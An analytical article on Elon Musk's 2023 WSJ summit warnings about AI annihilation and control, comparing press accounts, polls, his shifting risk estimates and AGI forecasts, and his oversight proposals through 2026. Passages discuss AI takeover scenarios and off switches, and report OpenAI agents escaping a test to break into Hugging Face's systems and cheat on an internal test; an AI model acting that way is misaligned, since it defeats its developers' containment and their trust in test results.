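# Elon Musk on AI risk at the 2023 Wall Street Journal CEO Council Summit

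## The London interview and how it was reported

On 23 May 2023, Elon Musk told the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit in London that artificial intelligence had a small chance of annihilating humanity. Thorold Barker, the paper's editor for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, interviewed him. Musk called the danger AI "going Terminator", after the 1984 film in which a military computer network tries to destroy humanity. He also asked for government oversight of AI and for a new company to compete with the two leaders at the time, Google DeepMind and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft.

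Barker and Musk also discussed whether Musk regretted buying Twitter, who might one day run his companies, and who would be fit to travel to Mars. Musk probably spoke by video. According to *Elon Musk to participate in Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit*, a preview by Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, he was due to open the event "virtually" at 2 p.m. Eastern time (7 p.m. in London). That was only the plan, and reporters who wrote afterwards placed him "at" the summit, which could mean by video or in person. The other speakers came mostly from finance and government, among them US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey and UBS chairman Colm Kelleher. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the technologist on the list.

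AI was already a major news story that spring. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had drawn more than 100 million users in two months, according to Business Insider. On 16 May, a week before the London interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. *May 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) reports that Altman encouraged policymakers to create a new agency for emerging technologies. That same evening, CNBC (2023) broadcast a long interview with Musk, whom it billed as chief executive of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and as Twitter's owner. Less than two weeks before the London interview, Musk had disclosed that Linda Yaccarino, until then head of advertising at NBCUniversal, would replace him as Twitter's chief executive. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2018, and in March 2023 signed the pause letter, an open letter that called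 for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

Two technical terms help explain what he told Barker. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the most capable humans. Neither term was widely known yet. In early April, Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults how much they had seen, read or heard about AGI, and defined the term in the question (*National Tracking Poll #2304010*, 2023).

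In London, Musk forecast that AGI was three to six years away, which would put it between May 2026 and May 2029. He added that the world was arguably on "the event horizon of the black hole that is artificial superintelligence". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return.

Fox Business' *Elon Musk raises concerns over advanced AI* described the forecast as being about "artificial generative intelligence". Three days after the interview, NewsBusters' *Musk Issues New Stark Warning on How AI Could Impact Humanity* (2023), published by the conservative Media Research Center, repeated the phrase and explained it as intelligence "that generates its own content". The forecast makes no sense on that reading, because ChatGPT's users already had generative AI (systems that produce text or images). Neither outlet put the phrase in quotation marks, so it is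 probably a paraphrase. On CNBC a week before the interview, Musk had used the correct term, "artificial general intelligence", in a passage that InvestorPlace's *What Does Elon Musk Really Think About AI?* reproduces. He may have misspoken in London, but it is more likely that a reporter confused the two similar phrases.

### The record and its variants

Quotations from the London interview are harder to check than those from the CNBC interview, for which CNBC issued an unofficial transcript. The Journal ran an article on the day of the London interview and two podcast episodes, but the public listings for those episodes, on Podchaser and in Audioboom's *Elon Musk Opens Up About His Hopes and Challenges for Twitter* (2023), have short summaries and no transcript. The wording that has circulated since comes from what reporters chose to quote, and they did not always quote the same thing.

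The sentence about annihilation, "It's a small likelihood of annihilating humanity, but it's not zero," has the firmest support. It appears in the same words in PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Third Horse' in Google-Microsoft AI Race*, a business news site's summary of the Journal's article, in Business Insider's *Elon Musk says it's not impossible for AI to control humanity* (2023), and in Prakash's *Elon Musk weighs in on a Google and Microsoft search rival* (2023), published in Fortune.

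Reports differ more on the wording of the more famous remark. Prakash quotes Musk as saying "There's a non-zero chance of it going Terminator". In the Fox Business version, AI is going "full 'Terminator'". *Elon Musk teases new AI project*, from the news site Axios, quotes only the fragments "not zero chance" and "Terminator". NewsBusters quotes him as saying "there's a small chance of it going Terminator".

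The difference between "non-zero" and "small" matters much more than whether Musk said "full". A 90 percent probability is also non-zero, so someone who read only the Axios version learned that Musk would not rule the event out, but not how likely he thought it was. "Small" adds an upper limit, though a vague one. NewsBusters may have blended two sentences, or Musk may have made the comparison twice in slightly different words. In either case, the annihilation sentence describes the chance as both small and above zero, which closely matches what he had said on CNBC: "Hopefully, that chance is small, but it's not zero." On CNBC he expressed only a hope that the chance was small, while in London, if the quotations are right, he said outright that it was. "Small, but not zero" is therefore the safest short version of his position.

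Musk also compared advanced AI to a genie, but the two surviving versions of the quotation differ in substance. Business Insider quotes him as saying, "If you have a genie that can grant you anything, that presents a danger." In the longer Fox Business version, the genie can grant you everything and "can also do anything", which "necessarily presents a danger". This suggests that the genie may be dangerous whatever people wish for, not only because they might make a harmful wish, and "necessarily" makes the warning close to a claim of logic. The longer version, with its doubled "that" clauses, reads like unedited speech, and an editor is more likely to have cut the extra words than to have invented them.

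The reports also differ on some smaller points:

- Musk described OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft as one that seems to work "fairly well" according to Prakash and Business Insider, and "very well" according to Axios.
- The oversight body he proposed is a possible state-run "insights committee" in Prakash's paraphrase. NewsBusters quotes him calling it an "insight committee" of "independent parties", perhaps with people from the industry's leading companies.
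- Prakash and Axios both put the start of Musk's own AI company, X.AI, in April. Taipei Times (2023), relaying a Financial Times report that cited Nevada business records, gives 9 March.

These differences don't change the main points of what he said, but they are a reason to distrust any argument that depends on one adverb from one outlet.

### What each outlet led with

The Journal presented the conversation in three ways. Its article, *Elon Musk Wants to Challenge Google and Microsoft in AI*, was a business story about a possible rival. One of the podcast episodes referred in its title to AI annihilating humanity. Audioboom's summary of the other describes a discussion of Twitter, including advertisers, free speech and interviews with presidential candidates, and does not mention AI.

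Other newsrooms' coverage differed in similar ways. The table shows what six of them put first and which of Musk's main points about AI each one reported.

| Outlet | Led with | Chance of destruction | AI controlling people | Oversight committee | Third horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Musk's new AI project | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| PYMNTS | The competitor to Google and Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
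| Fortune (Prakash) | A search rival, then Terminator, then Mars | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Business Insider | AI controlling humanity "to save it from itself" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fox Business | AI that eliminates or constrains human growth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NewsBusters | A "stark warning" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

("Third horse" was Musk's phrase for the new competitor.)

Every outlet reported Musk's remarks on the risk of destruction, but only Fox Business reported all four points. The omissions elsewhere gave readers different impressions of him. Axios portrayed him as an entrepreneur preparing a product who also had worries about AI, and left out his call for oversight in the same interview. NewsBusters portrayed him as a campaigner for regulation. It mentioned that he had founded X.AI and profits from AI, but omitted his argument that the field needed another competitor.

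The most serious omission is a sentence that softens the headline. Asked what kept him up at night, Musk said he did not think AI would try to destroy all of humanity, "but it might put us under strict controls". Fox Business and NewsBusters quoted this. Business Insider left out the quote but reported the idea behind it, an AI that takes charge for people's safety and becomes an "uber-nanny". Fortune, Axios and PYMNTS reported the outcome Musk considered unlikely, but neither the quote nor the milder outcome that, by his own account, worried him more.

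Only Axios reported that Musk said the United States had "the most advanced AI" when Barker asked him to rank it against China. It was also the only outlet to report his prediction that anything to which even modest intelligence can be applied would be automated in 10 or 20 years. Only Fox Business reported that he expected governments to use AI first in weapons. Prakash gave the longest explanation of why Musk linked AI to Twitter subscriptions. Musk feared that people would use AI to manipulate public opinion on social media, and he thought that requiring a verified phone number, a credit card and a small monthly payment made a fake account 10,000 times harder to create.

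Fortune also had to correct its story. On 24 May it said an earlier version had mistakenly reported that Musk discussed remote work at the conference, and that it had changed both the text and the headline. Musk had given long interviews to CNBC and the Journal within eight days and used much the same phrases about AI in each, including "double-edged sword", so it is easy to attribute a remark to the wrong interview without checking its date.

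### The Quinnipiac poll

NewsBusters backed up Musk's warning with an opinion poll released the day after he spoke. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2023) of 24 May was mainly about the coming presidential election, with a short section on AI. According to the release, which the local politics blog Only in Bridgeport reprinted, 54 percent of Americans think artificial intelligence "poses a danger to humanity" and 31 percent think it "will benefit humanity". Interviewers reached 1,819 adults by randomly dialling landlines and mobile phones between 18 and 22 May, and the margin of error was plus or minus 2.3 percentage points.

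The London interview could not have influenced the answers, because the calls ended the day before it. Musk's CNBC appearance and Altman's testimony, both on 16 May, came before the calls, but nothing in the release connects them with the answers.

Journalists loosened the poll's language much as they had loosened Musk's. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) changed "poses a danger" to "could threaten" in its headline and "will threaten" in its text, while NewsBusters changed it to "could be dangerous". These three phrases make different claims, and the poll data cover only the respondents' choice between danger and benefit.

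The same people were fairly calm about their own work. Among those with jobs, 24 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and 55 percent were not concerned at all. Concern has since grown. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, reported that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* puts the share in that poll who were concerned about their own jobs at 30 percent, up from 21 percent in 2025.

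NewsBusters concluded in 2023 that most Americans "seem to agree with Musk's warnings". Most did agree on the broad point that AI is dangerous. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from the same month, which the research group AI Impacts included in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), 61 percent believed that AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk. But a respondent can choose "danger" over "benefit" while thinking of fraud or propaganda, and fewer people agree when the question is about extinction. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated from an April 2023 survey that only 9 percent of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty.

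Public estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction varied widely between surveys. In March 2023 the polling firm Public First offered six options for the chance that an advanced AI drives humanity extinct within a hundred years, and the median choice was 1 percent. In June, Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100 and got a median of 15 percent. Musk's phrase "small, but not zero" could describe either figure.

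## The claim that AI might destroy or control humanity

At the summit in London, Musk described three possible futures. In the Terminator scenario, AI annihilates humanity, which he thought unlikely but possible. In the uber-nanny scenario, AI takes control of people for "the safety of all the humans", as Business Insider quoted him. This worried him more than destruction did, but he gave no probability for it. The third was an "age of abundance". Axios quoted him as predicting this "assuming that we're in a benign AI scenario", so the prediction does not indicate how likely a good outcome is.

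Musk had already made the film comparison on CNBC in 2014, when he mentioned "movies about this, you know, like Terminator" (Fortune, 2017). The comparison fits only the first future, because Skynet, the network in the films, is hostile, whereas the uber-nanny is benevolent.

### The genie argument

Musk's reason for seeing any danger at all was the genie comparison. In the fuller of the two surviving versions, it has these steps:

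1. A sufficiently advanced AI could do anything people asked of it.
2. "Anything" includes killing people or locking them up.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI could kill people or lock them up.

The conclusion follows, but it is only about what such a system could do. An airline pilot could crash the plane, but passengers board anyway because they have good reason to think the pilot won't. To show a real danger, Musk needed a further premise explaining why the system would do harm.

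His reported remarks in London partly explain how AI might destroy or control humanity. He expected governments to use AI first in weapons, in which case the people giving the orders would cause the harm. That makes killing likely, but not annihilation, since governments generally want their own populations to survive. The uber-nanny scenario suggests that harm could also come from an AI that pursues a decent goal, safety, through strict controls that people would reject. Neither remark explains why an AI would kill everyone.

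Musk had offered an explanation years earlier, in a clip presented in *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (Hackett, 2016). He imagined a hedge fund's AI whose only goal was to make its portfolio more valuable. Such a system might start a war for profit, without hating anyone, because its owners had left most of what they cared about out of its goal.

By 2024 Musk was stressing another cause, forcing AI to lie. According to *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*, a set of notes on his interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he said that avoiding this was the key to safety. His example was *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer turns on its crew. He took a similar view in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), saying the most important thing was for AI to be "maximally truth-seeking"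 and curious, and that such an AI would probably foster humanity. But honesty would not make the hedge fund's machine safe, since it could truthfully report that it was about to start a war and then start it. It is not obvious that curiosity would protect people either, since scientists are curious about mice but still harm them in experiments.

Musk forecast that anything needing even modest intelligence would be automated in 10 or 20 years, which could increase the damage done by a badly chosen goal. An AI that already runs factories and power grids can cause harm without having to persuade someone first, unlike an AI that only answers questions. However, Musk presented automation as a forecast about how people would live, and no report shows him connecting it to the genie.

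Musk now has a more direct argument that humans might lose control, as opposed to going extinct. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time. He reasoned that the gap in intelligence between AI and humans would be far greater than that between humans and chimpanzees, and that nobody expects chimpanzees to be in charge. The analogy is weak in one respect, because chimpanzees did not design humans or choose what humans would want.

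The tone of that interview was also very different from the one in London. Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that he had once said people would be pet Labradors at best. He answered that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures". He said the best picture of a future with AI was in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after a rich and comfortable society. When she objected that the humans in them had little agency, he said they had it "in their small way". In 2023 he had treated abundance and control by AI as separate futures, and the second worried him. By 2026 he largely treated them as one future and seemed content with it.

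### What "non-zero" asserts

"Non-zero" rules out only impossibility, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance is non-zero. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave the same answer about human extinction in August 2026, and told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that anything beyond "not zero" would be a guess. That answer is defensible from someone who has no good way to estimate the number, but it is nearly impossible to refute because even decades of safe AI would be consistent with it.

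Surveys can be just as vague. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that 42 percent of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit in June 2023 said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, but "potential" does not specify how likely they thought this was.

Musk did say that the chance was small, but small chances can differ enormously in what they imply. As an illustration, take a world population of 8 billion and multiply it by the chance that AI kills everyone:

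| Chance of annihilation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 10% | 800 million |

Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast, since in this example either everybody dies or nobody does. The calculation leaves out people who would otherwise have been born later. It also counts zero deaths for the uber-nanny scenario, which worried Musk more.

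Even the lowest figure in the table is very large, but the table shows only the size of the danger. Before acting, a government also has to know what a particular policy would do about it. Musk came close to arguing for action from the size of the danger alone in September 2023, when he told reporters that the consequences of AI going wrong were severe, "so we have to be proactive rather than reactive".

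A risk that is "small, but not zero" is a good reason to study policies that might reduce it, but it doesn't show which of them to adopt. If the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people is 10 percent, a law that lowers it by a thousandth of a percentage point would prevent 80,000 expected deaths. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, a law that halves it would prevent 4 million, fifty times as many. Laws can also do harm. If Musk is right about abundance, a law that delays AI also delays whatever cures and wealth AI would bring, and some people would die waiting. A law could even raise the risk, for example by moving development to a country with less careful developers.

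### Musk's estimates over time

Musk has also estimated the risk at other times, both before and after the London interview, and usually with a number. The outcomes he had in mind have varied:

- **November 2017.** He told employees of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that efforts to make AI safe had "a 5 to 10 percent chance of success", according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk warns there’s only a small chance artificial intelligence won’t kill* (2017).
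- **September 2023.** Four months after the London interview, he put the chance that AI kills everyone at "above zero" but low, as SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023) reported.
- **March 2024.** The notes on the Diamandis interview give his estimate of catastrophic risk as 10 to 20 percent.
- **October 2024.** In Riyadh he gave the same range for the chance that AI "goes bad", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*.
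- **2025.** PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*, from an archive of video quotations, has him calling the future 80 or 90 percent likely to be "awesome", with perhaps a 10 percent chance of something like *Terminator*.
- **9 September 2026.** Senator Ted Cruz said on television that Musk had told him the chance of AI wiping out humanity was 10 to 20 percent. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) adds that Musk had said this on Cruz's podcast and had mentioned a period of 5 to 10 years.
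- **23 September 2026.** He gave 央视财经 (2026), the finance channel of China's state broadcaster, odds of 90 percent for a prosperous future and 10 percent for a bad one.

Cruz was repeating an old remark, so his account is not evidence of what Musk thought in September 2026. TMZ dates the podcast to January, but Minton Beddoes placed it in 2025.

Musk's stated estimate changed most between September 2023 and March 2024, from "low" to 10 to 20 percent. Few people would call a chance of 10 to 20 percent "low", so either he had become more worried or he had used the word loosely. The only explanation on record is that he agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, which doesn't explain what changed his mind. It is also unclear whether the two men's estimates cover the same period. Royle gives Hinton's as 10 to 20 percent within three decades. If Musk meant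 the same range within ten years, and the risk is spread evenly over time, his estimate implies three times as much risk per year.

The outcome these figures refer to has also changed. "Goes bad" could include the uber-nanny scenario, which "wiping out humanity" excludes. The published Chinese text of the September interview describes the 10 percent as a risk of people being *replaced*. Life.ru's Russian report on the same interview, *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), calls it simply a negative scenario. The figures are therefore not repeated measurements of one quantity.

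In July 2026 Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he still saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would end humanity. He declined to give a number and talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. Just over a minute earlier he had said only that the risk was "not zero", the phrase he had used in London. The transcript site CEOInterviews.AI hosts a shorter cut of the interview, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). In the site's summary, Musk maintains the 10 to 20 percent estimate, but in its transcript the interviewer supplies that figure.

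Musk explained his calmer tone by saying that he saw no way to stop AI, so he had decided to look on the bright side. In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson much the same, that AI might be an existential threat and he could do nothing to stop it, according to Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026). This may be a reason to worry less, but a dangerous technology is more dangerous if nobody can stop or slow it.

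### The forecast of AGI

In London, Musk had forecast AGI between May 2026 and May 2029, but he soon moved to earlier dates. In the Diamandis interview, he gave even odds that AI would be better than any individual human by the end of 2025. He repeated that date in April 2024 to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund (Hogg, 2025, *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*). In Riyadh that October, he said AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by 2027 at the latest.

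Musk's later remarks are enough to test these predictions. In July 2026 he said AI was better at writing software than at least 90 percent of professional software engineers and would soon be able to do any job done on a computer or phone. In September he told CCTV Finance (央视财经) that Anthropic had built an AI that excelled at software engineering, but that nobody had yet built one that was good at engineering in the physical world. Designing a rocket is intellectual work, so by Musk's account AI was still short of AGI nearly nine months after his first deadline. The two years he allowed in Riyadh ran out in October.

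The London forecast has held up much better. Two months into its window, AI had already overtaken most professionals in one demanding occupation, and more than two years remain. The later Davos date also falls within that window. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was too harsh on the London forecast when he wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that a timeline from Musk "means nothing", but a person who names a new date every year will probably be close with one of them. Musk's date for AI that surpasses all humans combined has also moved later, from 2029 or 2030 in the Diamandis interview to about 2031 in the interview with The Economist.

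### Mensch and LeCun

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, told the New York Times in April 2024 that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI. He called the industry's fascination with it "very religious" and said talk of AGI was about "creating God".

This fails as an objection to AGI, because AGI is defined by the tasks a machine can do, and people do those tasks without being gods. Mensch expected AI to change work so quickly that people would have to retrain within about two years, which assumes machines with broad abilities. Hogg suggests that Mensch's wish for light regulation may explain why he played down the risks. Musk also had a commercial interest in AI, and neither man's interests determine who is right.

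Mensch's remark is a stronger objection to the genie analogy. A being that can do anything is supernatural, and Musk's "necessarily" depends on that unlimited power. Real AI systems have limits, so whether one is dangerous depends on its abilities and goals, which people have to discover by testing it. But an AI would not have to be all-powerful to be a threat, since great skill at designing weapons might be enough.

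Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accepted much more of Musk's picture. He said in Paris, three weeks after the London interview, that there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He still called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". According to Taylor, he gave several reasons. He said that expecting AI to take over the world meant projecting human nature onto machines, and that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch. He compared worrying about its safety now to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one, and said that turbojets became extremely reliable. He also said that developers would not build a system if they realised it was unsafe.

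The objection that people who fear AI are projecting human motives onto it is fair for Skynet, which is portrayed as holding a grudge, but it doesn't apply to the hedge fund's AI. That AI starts a war without wanting power, because war serves the goal its owners gave it.

An off switch is a safeguard as long as people notice the problem in time and the system is still running where they think it is. The second condition is less secure than it looked in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though this does not show that an AI could survive a determined shutdown.

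LeCun's best point is his turbojet comparison, because engineers do usually learn to make a machine safe by building it. But they learned partly from crashes that other engineers survived to study, and nobody would survive an annihilation to study it. AI developers can still learn from small failures, provided that those come first and resemble the large one.

His last reason depends on how developers behave, and Musk is a counterexample. Musk builds AI even though he has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 20 percent. He told The Economist that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because abundance was the most likely outcome.

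## The case for government oversight

Musk told Barker that he had been "pushing hard for a long time" for AI regulation, and that he had made the case to senators, members of Congress and the White House. He wanted to start with an insight committee. As Prakash and NewsBusters describe it, the plan had three steps:

1. The government forms a committee of independent people, perhaps with some members from the leading AI companies.
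2. The committee learns what the companies are building.
3. The committee proposes rules to make that work safe.

Since at least 2017, Musk had wanted governments to study AI before regulating it. On a Tesla earnings call that August, he said that any risk to the public "deserves at least insight from the government", because public well-being is part of the government's job. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) gives the remarks in full. Musk distinguished insight, in which officials would find out what was going on, from oversight, in which they would then decide which rules were appropriate. He also said he did not want anyone to stop developing AI, a position he had at least qualified by the time he signed the pause letter.

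Governments have good reason to learn about a technology before regulating it, because people who don't understand it tend to write rules that miss the danger or forbid harmless things. A committee that only observes also places little burden on developers. But this approach delays regulation. Six years after that earnings call, Musk was still asking for the first step, and by then he forecast that AGI was three to six years away.

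Reports of the London interview also omit most of the details a legislator would need. Musk is not on record as saying whether the committee could force a company to answer questions, how powerful a model must be for rules to apply, what the penalties would be, or how the rules would bind developers in other countries. The power to compel answers matters most because even monitoring depends on it. If answering is voluntary, the committee will learn least about companies that have serious problems to hide.

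### Elections and paid accounts

Musk also warned of a more immediate danger, the use of AI to manipulate voters. He expected some attempts to succeed, "if not this election, for sure the next one". He didn't define success, so even a campaign that changed a single vote would count, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

Musk's remedy was Twitter's paid, verified account, which had nothing to do with the committee. He claimed, without giving a source, that such an account was 10,000 times harder to create than an ordinary fake one. Twitter's basic subscription then cost $8 a month in the United States, so if "harder" means "more expensive", an ordinary fake account would have to cost less than a tenth of a cent. If it cost five cents, the subscription would be 160 times as expensive. The required phone number and credit card add something, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

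A 160-fold increase in cost would still ruin many spammers, since a million accounts would cost $8 million a month. But a foreign government trying to swing an election could afford $80,000 a month for 10,000 accounts. Payment also shows only that somebody has a working card, not that a person wrote the posts or that they are true. A genuine subscriber can still publish AI-written propaganda. Musk was also recommending his own product.

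### Talks with China

A week after the London interview, Musk flew to China and met senior officials. He warned them that an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence developed in China would threaten their government's sovereignty, according to VOA's *Musk Says China Detailed Plans to Regulate AI* (2023). In July he told two members of the US House of Representatives that Beijing was "definitely interested in working in a cooperative international framework". Butts adds in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* that Musk thought the biggest obstacle to regulation elsewhere was the fear that China would not take part.

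His argument to the officials was shrewd because it appealed to every government's desire to stay in power. But a government that fears superintelligence might try to build it before its rivals do rather than cooperate with them, and it has little reason to hold back unless it can check that they are holding back too.

Most of the evidence about these talks comes from Musk, whose company Tesla has a factory in Shanghai. China published rules for generative AI that July. The draft required a security assessment before release, but it also required products to reflect "core socialist values" and banned content that might disrupt social order. These rules govern what a chatbot may say, so a system could obey them all and still escape human control. China showed its interest more clearly in November 2023, when it and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI could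 cause "catastrophic" harm. Musk thanked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China to the summit that produced the declaration.

### The referee

On 13 September 2023, Musk joined more than 20 technology and civil-society leaders at a closed US Senate meeting on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked who favoured regulation, and Musk said almost everyone raised a hand. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) describe the executives as loosely endorsing regulation, with little consensus on what it would look like.

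Musk gave reporters a fuller version of his plan that day, which appears in Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'*. Under the plan, a group would study the situation and propose rules, the industry would object to some of them, everyone would reach "sort of a consensus", and the result would become law. This would give companies more power than they have under ordinary American procedure, in which an agency must consider objections but need not satisfy the people who raise them. If rules require consensus, one large developer can delay them for years.

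Musk compared the regulator to a referee in sport. He thought the country would probably get an AI agency "at some point", similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Federal Communications Commission. The FAA approves aircraft designs before airlines can fly them, so an AI agency on that model could keep a system off the market. But Musk was predicting an agency, and he did not say it should have that power. The day before the meeting, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had made a more specific proposal, which included licensing requirements for AI and a new federal agency to oversee it.

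On stage with Sunak in November, Musk conceded that regulation "will be annoying" but repeated that a referee was a good thing, Fortune reported in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*.

### Would the industry write its own rules?

Hawley called the Senate meeting "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and said the companies that created AI should not have a large role in regulating it. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the press could not attend. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, wrote that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Musk's advice fitted this pattern on at least one subject, since he told the senators not to worry about self-driving cars, according to Fortune (2023), and Tesla was trying to build them.

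Schumer replied that the subject was highly technical and lawmakers needed to hear from experts. He was right, but a committee can question companies in public without giving them seats. Musk's "perhaps" left open whether people from industry would be witnesses or members.

The record of FINRA, the self-regulatory body funded by American brokerage firms, gives some support to the senators. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. Labelling none is hard to defend, even though SLCG has its own reasons to find fault, since it advises firms that litigate over securities.

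Musk has supported a bill that would probably have applied to his own AI company. California's SB 1047 would have covered companies that spent more than $100 million on developing a model, or whose model passed a threshold of computing power. According to Quartz, its main requirements were safety testing, safeguards, and a kill switch that could shut a model down at once. The state's attorney general could have acted against developers whose models caused "severe harm". In August 2024 Musk wrote that backing the bill was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. Fortune (2024) reports that Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen opposed it, while Geoffrey Hinton supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

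SB 1047 had the thresholds and legal powers that the London proposal lacked, so Musk's support for it is the best evidence that he meant what he said about oversight. He has been less supportive of European law. Knudsen (2026) reports in *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer* that Musk complained that Europe's AI rules greatly slow development.

### Would regulation push AI abroad?

The investor Elad Gil accepted in 2023 that AI was an existential risk over the coming decades, but argued that regulating it then would "only send it overseas". Senator Ted Cruz warned that stifling innovation might let China get ahead. *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’* (Lazzaro, 2023) argues that venture capitalists and executives have a financial stake in leaving AI alone. That stake is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't refute it. Musk answered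 that China would cooperate, which nobody could verify.

A better reply is that a government can regulate the models sold in its market, wherever their developers are based. If a model must pass a safety test before anyone can sell it in the United States, a company gains little by moving abroad, because it still has to pass the test to reach American customers. Kahn compares this to medicines, where many countries' regulators rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration. But he notes that a government building AI for its own army doesn't need American customers. Market rules can therefore address Gil's worry about companies leaving, but much less of Cruz's worry about China.

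### Review by rivals

By 2026 Musk wanted the companies to do most of the checking themselves. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the most capable models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of its funding, the federal government would supervise it, and its board would include independent experts. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, models would have to pass them to be deployed in the United States.

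Musk called this a good starting point for discussion. He then described a lighter scheme to Minton Beddoes, and said he had suggested it to Hassabis before the essay came out. The leading companies, including Chinese ones, would hold a safety call every week or two. Before one of them released a model far more intelligent than any existing one, its rivals would have a week or two to test it online, without receiving the model itself. If they found a serious danger and the developer did nothing about it, they would alert the American or Chinese government, which could limit the release. He compared this to the film industry rating its own films.

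The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* treats the scheme as an elaboration of Hassabis's proposal, but Hassabis wanted a permanent body with its own experts and, eventually, its own tests. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all favoured outside testing and a body that could limit access to dangerous systems.

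Musk also reversed his reasoning about government. In 2017 he thought officials should study AI because they didn't understand it. In 2026 he said it was "quite difficult" for an official without deep technical knowledge to judge whether a model was safe to release, and concluded that competitors should judge instead. An insight committee could have given officials that knowledge.

The proposal appeared in the same week as news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on one of OpenAI's internal tests. Musk was probably not responding to the attack, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that he recorded the interview on the Monday, before OpenAI disclosed it.

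The attack still shows a serious weakness in Musk's idea. The models did the damage while OpenAI was testing them, but his reviewers would see a new model only a week or two before its release. His regular calls might have spread the news faster, but they would not have kept the models in their test environment.

Musk's main argument for the scheme was that competitors have an incentive to point out flaws in each other's models. As a recent example, he said Amazon had noticed that Anthropic's Mythos model posed cybersecurity risks and called the White House. In The Economist's interview, he approved of the government's power to intervene in that case. But competitors also have an incentive to exaggerate small dangers, since every week a rival is delayed is worth money to them. They would also have reason to go easy on each other, because the same few companies would review one another repeatedly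 and could expect leniency in return. Amazon is also a poor example of a pure competitor, because it is a major investor in Anthropic.

Minton Beddoes asked whether Altman would fear that Musk would steal his ideas. Musk answered that reviewers would only test the model. But rivals given early access for testing could also start training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation, unless the developer limited how many questions they could ask. Many people suspected that the Chinese company Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model partly through distillation.

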